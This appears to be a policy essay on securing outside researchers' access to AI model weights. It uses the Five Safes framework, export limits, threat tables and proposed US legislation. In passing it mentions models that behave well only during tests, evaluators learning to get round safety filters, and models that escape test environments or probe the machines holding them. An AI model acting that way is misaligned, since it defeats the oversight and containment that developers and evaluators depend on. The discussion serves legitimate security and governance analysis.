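Some tests can run without either side seeing the other's secrets. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operators. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which OpenMined, a non-profit, used an enclave to hold a model from Anthropic and a set of biology questions from the UK institute. Running the evaluation took less than two hours. The institute did not get the weights, and Anthropic could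 read the code that fed the questions to the model but did not get the questions themselves.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* adds that the test was small and that Anthropic supplied an open-source model in place of its own. The test showed that the procedure can work, but the weights it protected were already public. An enclave also suits a fixed list of questions better than interpretability research, where the team chooses each step after seeing the last result.

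### Models trained on confidential records

Secure research environments face a related problem because their users want to train AI models on confidential records and then take the models away. Some simple kinds of model store actual training records, and larger ones can memorise them. Hurel and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who partly reconstructed the training data of GPT-2, an early language model.

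DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER* explains that trained models carry a higher risk of encoding and re-identifying personal data than classical statistics do. In the 2022 project, Jefferson and colleagues produced recommendations to help secure research environments support AI projects securely, so that researchers could train models on relevant data at scale.

Environments have since chosen different rules. UK LLC, which links records from long-running studies of the UK population, does not let any AI model leave its environment, whatever its type or purpose. It encourages researchers to share their code inside the environment instead. HIC, which runs a research environment at the University of Dundee, treats models as a matter for disclosure control in its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*. It wants to discuss them at the start of a project because they "fundamentally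 change" how staff think about checking outputs.

UK LLC's rule is a fixed minimum, since no model may leave, however trusted the researcher is. But this means hospitals cannot use the models, which must stay where researchers trained them. HIC's approach allows more useful results but relies on its staff to recognise a dangerous model, which is harder than recognising a dangerous table. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes software that helps staff check statistical results, where a rule such as a minimum number of people per cell is easy to program. Nobody can check millions of model parameters for small cells in this way.

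A developer that gives outsiders access to model weights would have to both stop the weights from leaving its control and consider what personal information the outsiders could extract from them. Like patients whose records are shared under a data sharing agreement, the people whose details a language model has memorised are not party to the arrangement.

### An outside team in a controlled facility

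Suppose five university researchers want to find out whether a closed model behaves differently when it is being tested. They ask for three months of access to the weights. The developer offers them a room with isolated computers, a separate copy of the model and a staff member who checks anything they want to take out. The five dimensions fit this arrangement easily, but the difficulties differ from those that arise with access to records.

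| Dimension | Question for the developer | What is different about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this research worth the risk? | The findings may embarrass the developer, which also decides on the application |
| People | Can it trust the team? | A rival company or a foreign government may want what the team can reach |
| Settings | Can anyone remove the weights? | The model's own actions may breach the controls |
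| Data | How much of the model does the team need? | Blurring the weights changes the model under study |
| Outputs | Could the results help someone copy or misuse the model? | Checkers have few established rules |

The data dimension would lose the most usefulness if the framework were applied to model weights. A data holder can delete neighbourhoods from a survey to make up for poor vetting of researchers, and the file can still be useful. If a developer deleted or blurred some of a model's weights, outside researchers would be studying a different model, and their findings might not apply to the original.

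The developer could instead offer fewer internal details. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which evaluators can use some white-box methods without direct access to the parameters. The developer could also borrow a method that the US Census Bureau has used with synthetic data. Researchers would develop their analysis on an open-weight model at their university, and the developer would run the finished code on the closed model and check the results. This would work best if the two models were similar enough for the same code to be useful on both.

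### How much protection is enough

The objection that the Five Safes sets no standard also applies to access to model weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, this may mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes under the code, which doesn't specify what any of these involves. They think the three terms correspond to their own three levels of access. If they are right, a company could in some circumstances comply by giving evaluators only black-box access.

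Their levels describe how much evaluators can see, but not how secure that access is. Legislation on weight access would need to set a minimum for both. Without a minimum for access, a developer could comply by refusing all access, and without one for security, it could give the university team everything it asked for in a badly secured building. The Australian Act had both problems. Critics thought its protections were too vague, and universities could not get data.

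Hurel and colleagues come closer to a security standard. They rate each kind of access as low, medium or high for each kind of risk. For example, they rate reading a model's internals as high for theft because it gives a thief the most direct route. They rate the ability to alter the internals as the riskiest kind of access overall. But they call their ratings indicative and open to reclassification, and admit that some of the threats are hypothetical. A developer could use the ratings to decide where to concentrate its precautions, but not to decide when it has taken enough of them.

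A standard should still be easier to write for weights than for records. A data custodian has to decide what chance of re-identification is acceptable, and the actual chance depends on other datasets it may never have seen. One of a developer's main requirements is simply that no usable copy of the model may leave the facility, and engineers can test whether a facility meets that requirement against a given attacker. The objection remains because the framework would still not include this requirement, but drafters could more easily write it themselves.

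### What an export limit can replace

A limit on how much data the team can send out shows when trading between dimensions works. Suppose that the model takes up 500 gigabytes and that the facility lets the team export 100 megabytes a day. Copying the whole model would take:

500,000 MB ÷ 100 MB a day = 5,000 days

At 100 megabytes a day, copying a 500-gigabyte model would take 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. In a three-month project, which has about 60 working days, the team could remove 6 gigabytes, or 1.2% of the model, and nobody could run that fragment. If a thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, which would make the model somewhat worse, copying them would still take 1,250 days.

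The same limit protects confidential records much less. If a survey holds one kilobyte on each of 100,000 people, the entire file fits within one day's allowance. A user who is curious about a neighbour does not need to export anything, because one person's record is short enough to memorise. Leaking a small fraction of a patient file also seriously harms the patients in it, whereas a thief can do little with a small fraction of a model.

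The export limit slows a spy and an honest professor equally, so a developer can rely on it even when it has doubts about the team. The developer can't rely in the same way on a project review that depends on the applicant's word. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts argued that poor vetting undermines every other control, but their argument is weaker for model weights than for microdata.

The limit must apply to the team as a whole, since five people with separate allowances could copy the model in 1,000 days. It must cover every way data can leave the facility, including drives and personal devices. Team members, and anyone who steals their passwords, must be unable to change it. The developer's system administrators could still raise the limit, so it makes up for weak vetting of visitors but not of staff.

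Even a perfect limit only prevents someone from copying the weights through that route. Someone can also imitate a model by training another one on its answers, which is called distillation. Hurel and colleagues count this as a form of theft, and mention OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done it with OpenAI's models. A hundred megabytes of plain text is about 17 million words, so at that amount per day the team could take out a billion words of the model's answers in 60 days, which is a lot of material for training an imitation.

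Hurel and colleagues suggest, among other precautions, a contract forbidding evaluators to collect answers for distillation. A dishonest evaluator could ignore the contract, so protection again depends on vetting. The breach might leave no obvious trace, as with the advertising model that Culnane and Rubinstein imagined.

The developer could reduce the limit to one megabyte a day. That would still allow a written report, and it would cut the amount of text that could be taken out over the project to about 10 million words. But interpretability researchers often need to take away large files of measurements, and the lower limit might make their work impossible. Staff would also find it hard to check such files by eye, because measurements and weights are both just columns of numbers. For results of this kind, a size limit may protect the model better than a reviewer does.

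Some secrets about AI models are as easy to memorise as a patient's diagnosis. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can retrain a model or examine its safety filters may learn how to get around them. The method might be short enough to describe in a sentence. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another.

Offsetting weak controls in one dimension with strong controls in another is therefore safer for weights than for records if the danger is bulk copying, and about as risky if the danger is a secret someone can remember. A developer that rated its settings "high" because of the export limit would miss this difference. It might then accept weak vetting for a project whose team could learn how to defeat the model's safeguards, even though the limit would do almost nothing to stop them from taking that knowledge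 with them.

### Who might attack

To avoid that mistake, the developer needs to list the dangers separately and say who might cause each one. The Five Safes does not require this for weights or records, but people who work on AI security have already made such lists. Hurel and colleagues name likely attackers for most of the risks they list.

| Risk | Likely attackers | One suggested precaution |
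|---|---|---|
| Someone obtains a working copy of the model | State-sponsored groups, competitors | Systems that block exports |
| Someone learns enough to build a similar model | State-sponsored groups, criminals, competitors, insiders | Approval based on what evaluators need to know |
| Someone alters the model to behave differently | State-sponsored groups, criminals, insiders, competitors | None listed separately |
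| Sensitive information gets out by mistake | None, because nobody intends it | Security training |
| Access continues after the authorised period | State-sponsored groups, criminals, compromised evaluators | Passwords and other credentials that expire automatically |

This is more than the Five Safes requires, though it is not yet a full threat model. The table lists state-sponsored groups against every deliberate risk, so their presence does not help a developer decide which risk to deal with first. It also omits how capable each attacker is, which matters because a government that sends mass phishing emails calls for very different defences from one that recruits a member of the university team.

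The third row leaves a surprising gap, since Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to alter a model the riskiest kind of access. In the university team example, the developer can deal with most of that risk by giving the researchers a separate copy and destroying it afterwards, so that their changes would not reach the public.

RAND, a US research institute, had based its scheme on attackers' capability two years earlier. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker. The lowest is meant to protect against amateurs, the third against criminal syndicates and insiders, and the highest against the most capable states when the target is a top priority. A facility can test whether it meets the third level by hiring people to attack it as a criminal syndicate might, but it would be much harder to test whether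 its control over settings is "high".

Developers adopted the idea. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's levels to recommend how securely to hold models with particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in May 2025, listed criminal groups and corporate spies among the attackers that its stricter security standard had to stop. The standard did not cover state attacks that specifically targeted the company, or insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

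That last exclusion matters for outside access because a visiting researcher with white-box access is in much the same position as such an insider. A developer could therefore meet a published standard, name the attackers it defends against, and still have no stated defence against a dishonest member of the university team.

With weights, the model itself may also be an attacker, a threat no data custodian has had to consider. Hurel and colleagues distinguish attacks by people from misbehaviour by the model, such as covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend, but they concentrate on people. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". If the university team runs a capable model as an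 agent, with tools and the ability to execute code, the facility has to contain the model as well as the researchers, because the model, unlike a survey file, could look for a weakness in the computer that stores it.

On balance, the objection about threat models is weaker in practice for weights, because drafters can take attacker-based security levels from existing work. But a law that copied only the five headings would do more harm for weights than for data sharing, because it would omit the same human attackers and also give nobody a reason to consider the model itself as a possible threat.

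### Access that outlasts its approval

Culnane and Rubinstein objected that under the Five Safes, risk is assessed only once. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protection. In Five Safes terms, Meta's release was a licensed download. Meta had vetted the recipients, but it could not reassess the risk once they had the files, and it could not get the model back after the leak.

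A controlled facility prevents lingering access because the developer keeps the only copies of the weights and can close the room. For outside access, Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, regular checks on who still has access and a formal procedure for ending access. Their example of lingering access is a contractor that left a folder of instructions for Anthropic's AI open on the internet. The cause was a badly configured folder, not a forgotten account, so the case is weak evidence that evaluators often keep access they should have lost. Expiry dates are still worthwhile, even if the problem is rare, because they are easy to add.

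Short projects also help, because a user's circumstances have little time to change if evaluators have a model for less than a week. But they make for worse research. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have sustained access to the same version of a model, even after the developer has replaced it, so that others can repeat the work. Renewable approval would serve both aims. The university team could keep its access for another three months if the developer checked again and found no important changes in the team's members, the facility or the known threats.

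The model can become more dangerous during the project even if its weights stay the same, because researchers may find a new way to draw out abilities that nobody knew it had. A model that seemed harmless at first may later turn out to be good at breaking into computers. Similarly, a developer might extend the old approval to a new version, much as the Australian health department relied on an outdated review.

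Over a longer period, the danger from leaked weights usually falls. A stolen 2023 model would be of little use today because anyone can download a better one, but someone's medical history can embarrass them for the rest of their life. The need to keep a set of weights secret may therefore end within a few years, and a developer could relax its controls on older models. The objection about one-off approval is weaker for weights than for records if the weights stay in a facility and somebody has the job of reassessing, but it is just as strong if the weights are downloaded.

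### Lessons for legislation

Several American proposals would bring outsiders into AI companies, mostly to evaluate models rather than for academic research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

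Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due. If auditors need access to weights, someone will have to decide how to protect those weights in the meantime.

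Drafters could take their structure from the UK's Digital Economy Act, which requires a proposal to meet every condition separately. For white-box access, the conditions might be:

- An independent body has accredited everyone who will have access.
- The facility meets a published security standard that names the attackers it must withstand, including dishonest visitors and the model itself.
- No copy of the weights leaves, and neither does any model derived from them.
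- A limit on exports applies to the whole team, and nobody on the team can change it.
- Approval ends on a fixed date, or earlier if the model or the threat changes significantly.

A developer could still adjust its controls above these minimums, for example by giving a well-known team a larger export allowance than a new one. But it could not waive the building's security requirements for eminent researchers, or waive accreditation for people working in a secure building. The rule against removing derived models follows UK LLC's policy and would have a similar drawback, because other researchers would have to rebuild such models inside a facility to check the findings.

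These conditions should apply to government evaluators too. The Australian privacy regulator's objection to accrediting federal bodies automatically would be stronger for access to model weights, because an official who moved between several companies would learn secrets from all of them and so become a valuable target for a foreign government.

Accreditation should also be independent of the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That is an overstatement, because government institutes also test models, but the complaint does apply to the White House agreement, which lets companies hire their own evaluators. The federation proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. In the UK, the Statistics Authority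 accredits researchers, and a department that dislikes a researcher's findings cannot withdraw the accreditation.

A named standard would have to cover the evaluators' access as well as the model. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards. A model could meet those standards while evaluators examined it in a facility that no standard covered. Much can also depend on how a law defines its terms. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms that an earlier draft bill would define, whereas the Australian Act left the similar phrase "appropriately mitigated" to custodians' judgement.

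The standard should also be public, apart from details that would help an attacker. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Outsiders cannot judge whether an unpublished framework protects weights adequately or gives evaluators enough access.

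Reassessment needs a set date and a list of events that trigger it, such as a new version of the model, a security breach or an evaluator's move to a competitor. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Developers may release several generations of models in that time, so any security standard written when the bill passes should also be reviewed before it first applies.

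AI companies have at least as much reason to refuse requests for access as Australian data custodians did. A custodian seldom suffers from what researchers find in its records, but a developer may lose customers if researchers find that its model behaves well only during tests. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) proposes that developers set out how they make these decisions. A written procedure would make refusals more consistent, but the company would still be deciding whether to allow research that could harm its business.

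A law could let an applicant appeal to the new regulator, which would check whether the proposal met the published conditions. The company could then refuse a team because its facility was full or because a member had failed vetting, but not because it feared the results. This works only if the conditions are specific. If they required only "appropriate" controls, the company could always say the controls were not appropriate, and the regulator would have no firm basis for disagreeing.

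The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process", which would normally protect a company from an unjustified order. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill as a floor that states may build on. Hashim and colleagues describe the evaluators in the three bills as coming from the government or from verification organisations. A university team wanting to study a closed model's weights would still need the developer's permission, unless Congress or a state gave it a right to apply for access and somewhere to appeal.
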